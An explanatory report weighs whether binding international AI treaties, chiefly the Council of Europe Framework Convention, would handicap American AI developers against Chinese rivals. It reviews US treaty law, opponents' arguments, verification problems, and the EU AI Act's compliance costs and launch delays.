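# Would binding international AI treaties hold American developers back against foreign competitors?

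## What is a binding AI treaty, and what does the existing one require?

A binding AI treaty is a written agreement on artificial intelligence that creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. Governments have so far concluded one treaty devoted to AI in general, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The United States signed it in September 2024 and has not ratified it. Proposals for other treaties go much further, and some would limit how powerful a model a company may train.

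In the United States, the argument over such treaties is largely about competition. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese. Opponents say a treaty would slow American companies while their rivals stayed out or cheated. Supporters answer that shared rules can hold everyone to the same standard, spare companies the cost of conflicting national laws, and make it safer for each side to hold back. No treaty yet limits what an American company may build, so the evidence for either view is indirect. The answer also depends heavily on the kind of treaty, which people often don't specify.

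### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties bind states and affect companies indirectly, through national law. Suppose the United States agreed in a treaty that developers must test new models for some danger. Congress or a federal agency would have to write the test into American law, and developers would then answer to an American regulator or court, not to the other countries. Companies in two countries that joined the same treaty can therefore face quite different rules if one government carries out its promise strictly and the other does the minimum.

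Signing a treaty usually only signals that a government intends to join it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory should not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join, but it need not carry out the treaty's duties. Those duties apply only once the government has ratified the treaty, formally agreeing to be bound, and the treaty has entered into force, which normally takes a set number of ratifications.

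Treaties are unusually hard to complete in the United States. The Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. If the Senate consents, the president can then ratify the treaty but doesn't have to. Even a mild treaty can fail in the Senate. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities drew heavily on existing American law, but in December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of two thirds.

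Even a ratified treaty may give a regulator nothing to enforce. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is domestic law only if its terms are meant to have that effect or Congress has passed a statute to carry it out. A clause that requires governments to adopt measures almost certainly needs such a statute, or an existing law that provides for those measures.

A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally just as a treaty does. Some executive agreements are approved by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, as was the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020. Presidents make others alone, but those generally give regulators no new power over companies, and the next president can easily drop them. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in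 2016 without a Senate vote. Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

Where a treaty allows it, a state can also make a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision's effect for that state. Most modern treaties also allow withdrawal after a notice period. American presidents have used such clauses without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did when he left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A binding treaty is thus harder to leave than a pledge, though not much harder for a determined government.

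### Human-rights conventions, common standards and limits on development

The phrase "binding AI treaty" covers at least three different things.

A human-rights convention requires governments to ensure that AI does not violate rights people already have, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The Framework Convention is one example. Its costs fall mainly on those who use AI to make decisions about people, and on developers to the extent that their customers need documents and safeguards from them.

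A treaty on common safety and testing standards would require each party to demand the same tests, reports or security measures from its developers, roughly as aviation treaties do for aircraft. Developers would have to do the compliance work, but they could save money by doing it once instead of separately for each country, so the treaty might raise or lower their costs overall.

Limits on development would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) or building systems above some level of capability. These limits exist only in proposals and draft texts. They raise the strongest competitive concern, because a company that obeyed them would give up technical progress, and a rival that secretly broke the agreement could take the lead.

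A strong objection to a cap on training may therefore have almost no force against a rights convention. Likewise, the mildness of the Framework Convention does not show that a cap would be harmless.

Voluntary declarations, which can be mistaken for treaties, create no legal obligations. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with its convention lists it among the "political declarations" that inspired the negotiators. GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, also distinguishes the convention, which puts legal obligations on the states that ratify it, from the nonbinding instruments that came before it.

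Extraterritorial rules, by contrast, fully bind companies without any treaty. The EU's AI Act applies to an American developer that sells its models in Europe, regardless of which treaties the United States has signed. The cost of complying with it is a cost of selling in Europe, and the United States can't lower that cost by refusing to ratify a treaty.

### What the Framework Convention requires

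The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven outside states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the members, the EU and the outside states that took part in the drafting may sign the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). China did not take part, so like any other outside state it can join only after the convention is in force, and only if every existing party consents to inviting it.

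It is a framework treaty. A 2024 note in a University of North Carolina law journal, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), cites a UN definition of that term: a legally binding agreement that sets broad commitments and leaves the details to national legislation or other instruments. The convention fits the definition closely. Nearly all its duties have the form "each Party shall adopt or maintain measures" towards some end, and the ends are general ones:

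- AI activities must be consistent with human rights, and states must seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including judicial independence.
- States must provide for transparency and oversight (including ways to identify AI-generated content), accountability for harm, equality, privacy, and, "as appropriate", the reliability of AI systems.
- People whose rights an AI system may significantly affect must have enough information to contest its decisions, and a way to complain to an authority. As appropriate for the context, people should also learn that they are dealing with a machine.
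- States must have a framework for managing risk, with documentation, monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes.

The convention's strictest provision, in Article 16, requires each party to assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed for uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not require the party to impose either one. The convention contains no licence requirement, compute threshold or limit on capability.

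A government has wide freedom in how it meets these duties. "Adopt or maintain" means that existing law may be enough, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms this. The measures may consist of guidance, industry agreements or other steps without legal force. According to the report, the convention creates no new human rights and does not expressly regulate the economic and market side of AI. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it shows what the drafters thought they had agreed, and a government that wanted to do little could cite it in its defense.

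The convention excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. That exemption applies whatever type of body carries out the activities, so an American company doing intelligence work for the government could be exempt, as could the agency itself. If a system is also used for other purposes, the convention still covers those uses.

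The treaty also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion matters most to a frontier developer because it covers most of what happens before release, including the training run. But the drafters expected systems that later go into use to comply in principle, "including in regard to their design and development", so a developer could not ignore the rules during training and then release the system as if they had never applied.

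The treaty's enforcement is weak. Each party must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but its interpretations are not binding. States in dispute are to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. The treaty provides for no international inspectors or fines. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints from commentators that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms and creates loopholes, and the text gives their complaints some support.

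### Private companies under Article 3(1)(b)

Negotiations on the convention nearly failed over whether it should cover private companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's account of the talks that January, describes a stalemate over an American-led effort to limit the obligations to public bodies. The United States and allies including Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign. PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, opposed the limit and had always held that the treaty should cover private actors.

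The negotiators settled on two tracks. The strict track, set out in Article 3(1)(a), applies the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. Those private actors include companies working under a government contract, so a developer that supplies a system for deciding welfare claims is on the strict track for that work.

Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private activity. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from that activity in a manner that fits the convention's object and purpose, and must declare how it will do so. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

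The second method requires a state to have measures of some kind. The explanatory report says that merely acknowledging the risks is not enough, but it accepts that new legislation may be unnecessary and that the measures may be administrative or voluntary. The drafters expected states using this method to change their approach over time as their regulation of the private sector evolved, but that expectation, stated in the report, does not set a deadline.

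The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, reproduces the three declarations on file, which show how much parties can differ in their commitments on private actors. The EU says it will use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on its market, make them available or use them there. Norway also chose to apply the principles and obligations to private actors, in a single sentence that names no statute. Ukraine chose the other option and declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" towards private entities, but it did not name any. The rest of its wording on the point largely repeats Article 3(1)(b).

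The EU's declaration changes very little for American companies, because the AI Act already applies to those that sell in Europe. Ukraine's declaration shows how little a state has to write to satisfy the duty to declare. Given what the United States fought for in the negotiations, an American declaration would probably look more like Ukraine's than the EU's.

### Is the convention in force?

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026, the Treaty Database still listed 21 signatures, one ratification and no date of entry into force.

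The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If all four had come on 5 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

Several websites report this incorrectly. For example, an August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, said that the convention had passed the ratification threshold and would take effect on 1 November 2025, and that the United Kingdom, France and Norway were among the states that had ratified it. The register lists the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and has no separate entry for France.

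Richard Verma, then a deputy secretary of state, signed the convention for the United States in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The signature still stands, but the treaty register shows no American step since then, neither a ratification nor a declaration on private companies. The convention does not bind the United States and places no duty on any American company. That would be true even if a president had sent the text to the Senate, which the register would not show.

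### What ratification would change for an American developer

The convention does not apply directly to businesses, as Inside Privacy's *Council of Europe Adopts International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a post on a law firm's blog, points out. If the Senate consented, the president ratified the convention and it entered into force, the first changes would be inside the federal government, which would have to file its declaration, name an oversight body with real powers and expertise, and report on what it was doing about private-sector risks.

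Government suppliers would probably feel the effects first. An agency bound by the convention would need documentation, risk assessments and complaint procedures for systems that significantly affect people's rights, and would most naturally require them in its contracts. Agencies already ask for some of this. A developer with no government customers might see no change if Washington relied on existing consumer-protection, privacy and discrimination law.

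The word "maintain" could constrain the United States more over time. If the country met its obligations by pointing to existing laws, repealing those laws without a substitute could put it in breach. This would restrict a future Congress, but only to a limited extent, because a party can withdraw. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so notice given on 10 January would end the obligations on 1 May.

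Ratification would not change how domestic law treats the size of training runs or the release of new models. It would not exempt anyone from the AI Act, and it would put no obligation on a Chinese developer in China. The competitive objection is therefore partly correct, because the United States would take on duties that its main rival did not have. But those duties are light, and Washington would have wide discretion over how to carry them out, so the cost difference between American and Chinese developers would be small unless Congress chose to make it large, which it can already do without a treaty.

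The convention would do little for the supporters' case either. Article 22 lets every party give wider protection than the convention requires, so it does not free developers from conflicting national rules. It also would not resolve the differences among American states' rules. The only reservation it permits lets federal countries join on terms that respect the division of power between the central government and the states. If the United States used it, the convention would apply to the federal government, but in matters that belong to the states, Washington would only have to pass the provisions on to them with a favourable opinion and encourage them to act.

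A more serious worry is that the convention might expand. Its preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues, and one of those could in principle deal with frontier models. The amendment rules offer some protection, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so the United States would have a veto once it had joined. The drafters envisioned major changes coming through separate amending protocols, which under general treaty law bind only the states that accept them. An American president who wanted to join one as a treaty would again need the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

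## How does the case against a binding treaty run?

American opponents of a binding AI treaty began their campaign while diplomats were still negotiating the Framework Convention. On 24 January 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association, Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance, all trade groups, wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken asking him to keep binding standards for private industry out of the text (SIIA, 2024). Writers at think tanks later argued against AI treaties in general, and the Trump administration has made a similar case at international summits since 2025.

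The full argument goes roughly like this. The United States leads the world in AI, and the lead brings wealth and military power. China is working hard to close it. Any binding rule takes time and money from the companies that hold the lead, and most foreign governments have little reason to limit that burden because they have no leading AI companies of their own. If a rule turns out badly, Congress can't easily fix it. Courts and regulators will make American companies obey it anyway, while the Chinese government can sign the same treaty and let its companies ignore it. The United States would then bear the treaty's burden without getting the restraint that China had promised.

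The case against a binding treaty combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: compliance costs would slow developers, foreign rule-makers would single out American firms, Congress would lose control of an unsettled field, and democracies would comply while authoritarian rivals cheated.

For all four, it matters whether the cost is absolute or relative. A rule's absolute cost is what a developer pays to comply, and its relative cost is how much more that developer pays than its rivals do. Suppose a treaty requires tests that cost $10 million per model. If an American and a Chinese developer both pay, the relative cost is zero. If only the American pays, it is $10 million. Similarly, a three-week delay before release hurts an American company's competitive position only if its rivals can release without waiting. Opponents often conclude that a rule would help China because it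 would be expensive, but they also need to show that Chinese developers would pay less.

### Compliance costs

The trade groups objected that rules were piling up. The leading companies had already promised the White House that they would have new systems tested externally before release and label AI-generated content. SIIA and its co-signatories wrote that adding binding duties might conflict with those pledges and could derail the progress already made. A year later, in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) described American companies dealing with a growing set of regulations, voluntary commitments and best practices from home and abroad. They noted that many AI companies had refused to release models in Europe because of EU rules.

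Engineers and lawyers spend time on the documents and tests a treaty requires that they could have spent on the product, and the company may have to hold a finished model back until that work is done. Even a few weeks' delay may matter, because a new model can overtake the best one within months.

The burden must meet several conditions, though, to put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. One is that the treaty requires something they don't already do. The trade groups weakened their own case on this point, because a treaty that demanded outside testing and labelling would have added little for companies that had already pledged both. It would have made the pledges harder to drop, but that is a smaller burden than starting from nothing.

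The rival must also escape the burden. It could do so if it were based in a country that hasn't joined the treaty, or in one that has joined but enforces it loosely, as long as its government doesn't independently impose similar rules. Much depends on how Congress writes the law. If the law covered every model sold in the United States, a Chinese developer selling there would have to comply too. If it covered every model developed in the United States, an American company would still bear the cost of complying when it sold in Brazil or Indonesia, where its Chinese competitors would not.

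Finally, the cost has to be large enough to change what a developer does. A few million dollars means little to a company that spends billions on compute, though it could bankrupt a start-up. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that for small firms, the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, means endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines. Some have blocked European users instead, he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The complaint is fair, but a small French company has to comply with the same law and can't avoid it by leaving the European market. The burden Vance described depends much more on a company's size than on its nationality.

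Of the three kinds of treaty, this claim best fits one on common safety and testing standards, which would mostly require compliance work. The claim has little force against the Framework Convention, which leaves governments so much choice about how to treat private companies. It understates the problem with limits on development, because a company barred from training a larger model loses the model itself, a much greater loss than the time spent on paperwork.

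### Foreign rule-makers and American firms

The trade groups cited the EU's Digital Markets Act as evidence that foreign rule-makers single out American firms. The act is a competition law that puts special duties on large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". In 2023 the Commission named six companies, five of them American and none European. SIIA and the other groups wrote that those five together invest more than $60 billion a year in research and development, and accused European lawmakers of targeting American firms to make room for European ones.

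McBride and Thierer see the same motive in many more places. They argue that governments that build little AI want a say in the rules, and that numerous countries are working together to "hamstring" American ambitions. In Paris, Vance complained of reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said America would not accept it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, are more worried about Chinese rule-makers. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and they think Beijing would use such a body to spread the AI leader's technology and slow the leader down with regulation.

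This claim has some merit, because a rule can fall mainly on Americans without mentioning nationality. If a treaty covered only companies that trained models with more than a certain amount of compute, and most of those companies were American, American companies would bear most of the burden, whatever the drafters intended.

But a threshold puts American developers at a relative disadvantage only if it also spares their closest rivals, and the trade groups' own example is weak evidence of that. The sixth gatekeeper, which they did not name, was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The law therefore covered the largest Chinese competitor in the field, although European competitors escaped it. An AI treaty with a threshold high enough to spare small European companies would probably still cover the largest Chinese developers, if China joined.

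The argument also depends on the treaty making the unfair treatment possible. The EU passed the Digital Markets Act without a treaty. The trade groups warned Blinken against "relinquishing" regulatory authority to an unelected European body, but the Council of Europe would have gained no power to regulate American companies, and it did not write the law they objected to. A treaty would make things worse if it gave foreign regulators new powers over American companies or encouraged more countries to copy European rules. The second is quite plausible, and opponents could emphasize it more than they do.

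The trade groups also have a business interest in the matter. Chamber of Progress has counted Amazon and Google among its corporate partners, and both are gatekeepers. This helps explain why a short letter about an AI treaty contains two paragraphs on a competition law, though it doesn't make the count of gatekeepers wrong. The trade groups also don't represent everyone in the industry. By September 2026, several American AI leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown in development, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

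### Congress and an unsettled field of law

In January 2024, American lawmakers were still deciding how to regulate AI. Members of Congress had held dozens of hearings and introduced hundreds of bills that session, and state legislatures were considering more than 170. SIIA and its co-signatories told Blinken that handing the decision to a European body at that moment would be "reckless and restrictive" for American lawmakers.

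Later events give their argument some support. They praised Joe Biden's executive order on AI as historic, and Donald Trump revoked it a year later. If a treaty had made the American policy of 2024 an international obligation, the new administration would have had to keep that policy, renegotiate the treaty or withdraw from it. People who regretted the revocation might count that constraint in the treaty's favour. The technology changes even faster than the politics, so a treaty with precise technical terms could be out of date before the parties agreed to amend it.

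McBride and Thierer also worry that an accord limiting what AI systems can do might limit speech, and that other countries might press the United States to give up some First Amendment protection in the name of safety. This argument is legally weak, because in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement override constitutional rights. Congress would also keep more control than the trade groups suggested, because it could pass a statute that overrode a treaty in American courts even after the Senate had approved it, though the United States would then be in breach of its obligations to the other parties.

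McBride and Thierer make a stronger argument when they ask who decides what "safe" or "fair" means. People within a single country disagree about which models are well behaved, so a treaty that uses such words must either leave them vague or adopt one side's answer. McBride and Thierer criticise the Framework Convention for leaving them vague. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the fear that a treaty would constrain America, because a vague text leaves Congress plenty of discretion.

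The claim is mostly about who should make American law, and it could be entirely correct without American companies losing anything to their rivals. Four further things would have to be true for it to show a relative cost:

- The treaty is specific enough to rule out laws that Congress would otherwise pass.
- The United States stays bound for long enough to matter, despite its right to withdraw.
- The treaty's rule is worse for American developers than the one Congress would have chosen.
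- Rival governments remain free to change their own rules.

The last of these is easy to imagine if China stays outside the treaty. The third is uncertain because Congress might choose lighter or stricter rules than a treaty would. The 170 state bills suggest that companies would still be regulated even if the United States refused to join.

### Compliance by democracies, cheating by rivals

This is the most serious of the four claims, and the think-tank writers give it the most attention. They tend not to distinguish between its three versions: China might refuse to join, it might join and cheat, or it might gain from a treaty that everyone obeyed.

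McBride and Thierer rely on the first version when they write that global agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They point out that China refused to sign even a nonbinding blueprint on military AI. But a refusal to join is public, so the United States would know about it before ratifying. It could then avoid the mistake of going ahead alone by declining to be bound, or by accepting limits only if China did too.

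R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which the Washington think tank published in May 2026, a week before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, gives the clearest account of how a treaty could put the party that obeys it at a disadvantage. The other party may leave openly and build what it likes, as Japan did with its navy in the 1930s, or stay in and break the rules in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Either way, the faithful party has organised itself around limits that its rival no longer respects. Secret cheating is harder to guard against, because the United States would keep obeying without knowing that its rival had stopped. The R Street Institute thinks AI is especially exposed to both dangers because it has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage to measure. The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what the model can do, and permitted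 research looks the same as forbidden research. McBride and Thierer add that monitors would need deep access to models, data and code, and that neither companies nor governments are likely to grant it.

Dodge and Hochberg, writing in July 2026 for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that works mainly on nuclear and defence policy, explain why they expect China to cheat on a treaty and the United States to comply. American courts and agencies enforce the laws that carry out a treaty. In China the Communist Party stands above the law and can choose not to enforce it against a company. Chinese leaders can therefore count on American compliance without complying themselves. This is a good reason to expect unequal compliance, but Dodge and Hochberg also state as fact that Beijing "intends to cheat". Their evidence is China's conduct under trade agreements and German and Soviet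 violations of arms treaties. That record makes cheating plausible but can't establish what Chinese leaders intend to do about AI.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China, being behind, would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. Whether a follower gains even when it obeys the rules depends on the kind of limit. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind, and both countries agree to freeze training at the level American models have now reached. American developers must stop at once, while Chinese developers can legally continue for six months until they catch up. If the treaty instead halves everyone's pace, the gap in capability stays the same, and Chinese developers need twelve months to reach today's American level. A ceiling therefore eliminates the leader's lead even if both countries comply, while an equal slowdown does so only if the follower secretly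 keeps up its old pace.

What a cheater gains depends on what the treaty forbids. A Chinese developer that faked a safety test under a standards treaty would save the cost of the test and perhaps a few weeks. If China joined the Framework Convention and ignored the duty to let people contest automated decisions, Chinese developers would gain almost no advantage over OpenAI. But a developer that secretly broke a cap on training could build a more powerful model than any American company was allowed to, and then use it to speed up its research. The fourth claim is therefore strongest against limits on development, where the first claim is least relevant.

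Even against such limits, the argument establishes a large relative disadvantage only if China could hide a violation long enough to profit from it and American developers could not catch up after discovering it. The main factual dispute is therefore how well anyone could check compliance. Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" and argue for this in the middle section of their paper. They disclose in a footnote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote that section, with their editing, from ideas in a conversation with one of them. The disclosure is to their credit, but it is also a reason to check the section's claims against its sources.

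### The government's version

Trump administration officials have used all these themes, though the best-known American refusal concerned a declaration rather than a treaty. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the United States declined to sign a text calling for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* called it an "international treaty" in its headline, but the article describes a declaration with no apparent means of enforcement. The United Kingdom also declined to sign, but more than 70 governments and international bodies signed, including China, India and the EU.

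Since the declaration was not binding, signing it could not have imposed compliance costs on any American company. The refusal is evidence of the administration's general view of international AI policy. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off, but he did not reject every international rule. He said the world needed regulatory regimes that would foster AI rather than strangle it. The foreign rules he complained about by name, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), apply extraterritorially but are not treaties.

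*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the same day by the R Street Institute, a think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of European-style regulation. Adam Thierer is a senior fellow there, so the Lawfare article he wrote with Keegan McBride, the 2026 paper on dialogue with China and the praise for Vance's speech are all linked to one institution and should not count as three independent judgements.

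Trump was blunter at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. In remarks carried by Xinhua, he said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and would not stifle the growth of something he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the country would monitor the technology through its own Justice Department. Trump had just announced that the government would call AI "super intelligence". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) relays a Fox News report that he said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China.

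That last remark matters because, if it is true, any delay does more harm. If AI is a race with a finish line and the winner takes everything, even a small relative setback could be disastrous. If companies will instead go on competing year after year, as they do in most industries, a three-week delay costs about three weeks of sales. Opponents of treaties usually assume something close to the first view, and they seldom defend it.

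On 19 November 2026 Trump returned to the subject in Shenzhen, at a meeting of leaders from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). News reports differ on an important word: whether he opposed "globalist" or "robust" regulation of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) also has "globalist regulation", and Castillo and Kurtenbach's Associated Press report, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026), has him opposing "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on reports from the White House press pool, has "any form of robust regulation".

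No official transcript seems to be available to confirm which word Trump used. "Globalist" is more likely, given what he had said at the United Nations two months earlier. That word would leave room for firm American rules, whereas "robust" would seem to exclude them too. Either way, the president opposes a treaty that limits development. He also told the meeting that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, so the disagreement is over who should manage them.

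### What the opponents would accept instead

Most of these opponents are willing to talk to China. McBride and Thierer call dialogue on AI safety "wise". The R Street Institute recommends continuous talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It fears that talks will drift into binding commitments, especially if the Treasury Department leads them and wants something to announce at a summit. The trade groups praised the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. These opponents object to legal obligation much more than to testing or cooperation, so their case depends partly on how well voluntary cooperation works.

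Dodge and Hochberg, who consider multilateral AI frameworks "a diversion at best", want the harsher approach of having the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, cloud access, software and skilled people. They believe such controls could hold for about ten years if well enforced. The Trump administration took a step in this direction days before the APEC speech, when it moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

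Dodge and Hochberg argue that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but their evidence is at least as much of a problem for this policy of denial, which depends on knowing where the chips are and who is using them. They describe how people get around existing export controls. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If the United States could track chips well enough to hold China back for a decade, it would already have much of the information it needed to check a cap on training.

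## What do foreign AI rules cost American developers, and do rivals pay the same?

American developers already have to obey foreign AI rules. The EU's AI Act applies to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce its rules for these models on 2 August 2026. Those rules resemble what a treaty on common safety and testing standards would probably contain, so their costs are a good guide to what such a treaty might cost. The law is too new for anyone to have measured those costs well, but economists know much more about the costs of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

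### The AI Act's rules for models

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers must also give technical information to companies that build products on the model.

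Further duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave), reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. None of these rules limits how large a model a company may train.

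The law firm Steptoe explains that the EU's rules give a provider the same duties wherever it is based. The drafters wanted European and foreign companies to compete on equal terms, according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025). If a provider breaks the rules, the Commission can restrict access to its model or fine the company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

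Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The list includes neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and probably face closer scrutiny and larger fines than signatories, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

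In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for many "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028. But the Omnibus repealed nothing already in force and added two new bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. Frontier developers therefore still have the same duties as model providers.

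Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of questions. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Many providers had not done even the simpler paperwork when enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found gaps in many of the published training-data summaries.

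### The cost of compliance

The most useful estimate for large models comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. The analysis divides what a provider would spend on extra evaluations, documents and quality controls by the investment needed to build the model. It assumes that five additional employees on San Francisco salaries would spend three months evaluating a model trained with 10^24 operations, and longer on larger models. It also adds the price of outside evaluators, based on interviews and testing costs in other regulated industries.

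| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These are rough estimates from an organisation that wanted stricter rules. It based them on a European Parliament draft, before the final Act or any technical standards existed, and left out copyright duties and revenue lost to a late launch. It also compared the compliance cost with the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for its next model. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million, and the compliance cost is about 1.4% of that.

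Still, the estimate would have to be far too low for compliance to become a major expense for frontier developers. It was based on the strictest text then under negotiation. If compliance cost twenty times what The Future Society estimated, a company would spend about €28 million on it for a model that cost €2 billion to build.

Some estimates of the percentage are much higher. Yew and colleagues cite figures of up to €400,000 per system and 17% of development costs. The 17% figure comes from a 2021 study for the Commission, which gave it as a maximum for high-risk systems whose makers started without quality controls. A burden of that size could ruin a small product, but we can infer little from it about the cost for GPT-4 or its successors.

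The industry disagrees that the burden is small. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the code's demands disproportionate, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025). The Decoder reported that Google signed the code despite worrying about slower approvals and having to reveal trade secrets. A calculation based on salaries would miss such burdens. But some of the work isn't new. Tech Policy Press points out that only a handful of companies face the strictest rules, and that many of them had already promised to do similar things at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

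### Products that arrive late in Europe

A delayed launch can cost far more than the paperwork. The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI found that, compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

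Using public sources, GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation, usually data-protection law. Companies had particular trouble with training on personal data and features that handle images, sound or live video. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for models.

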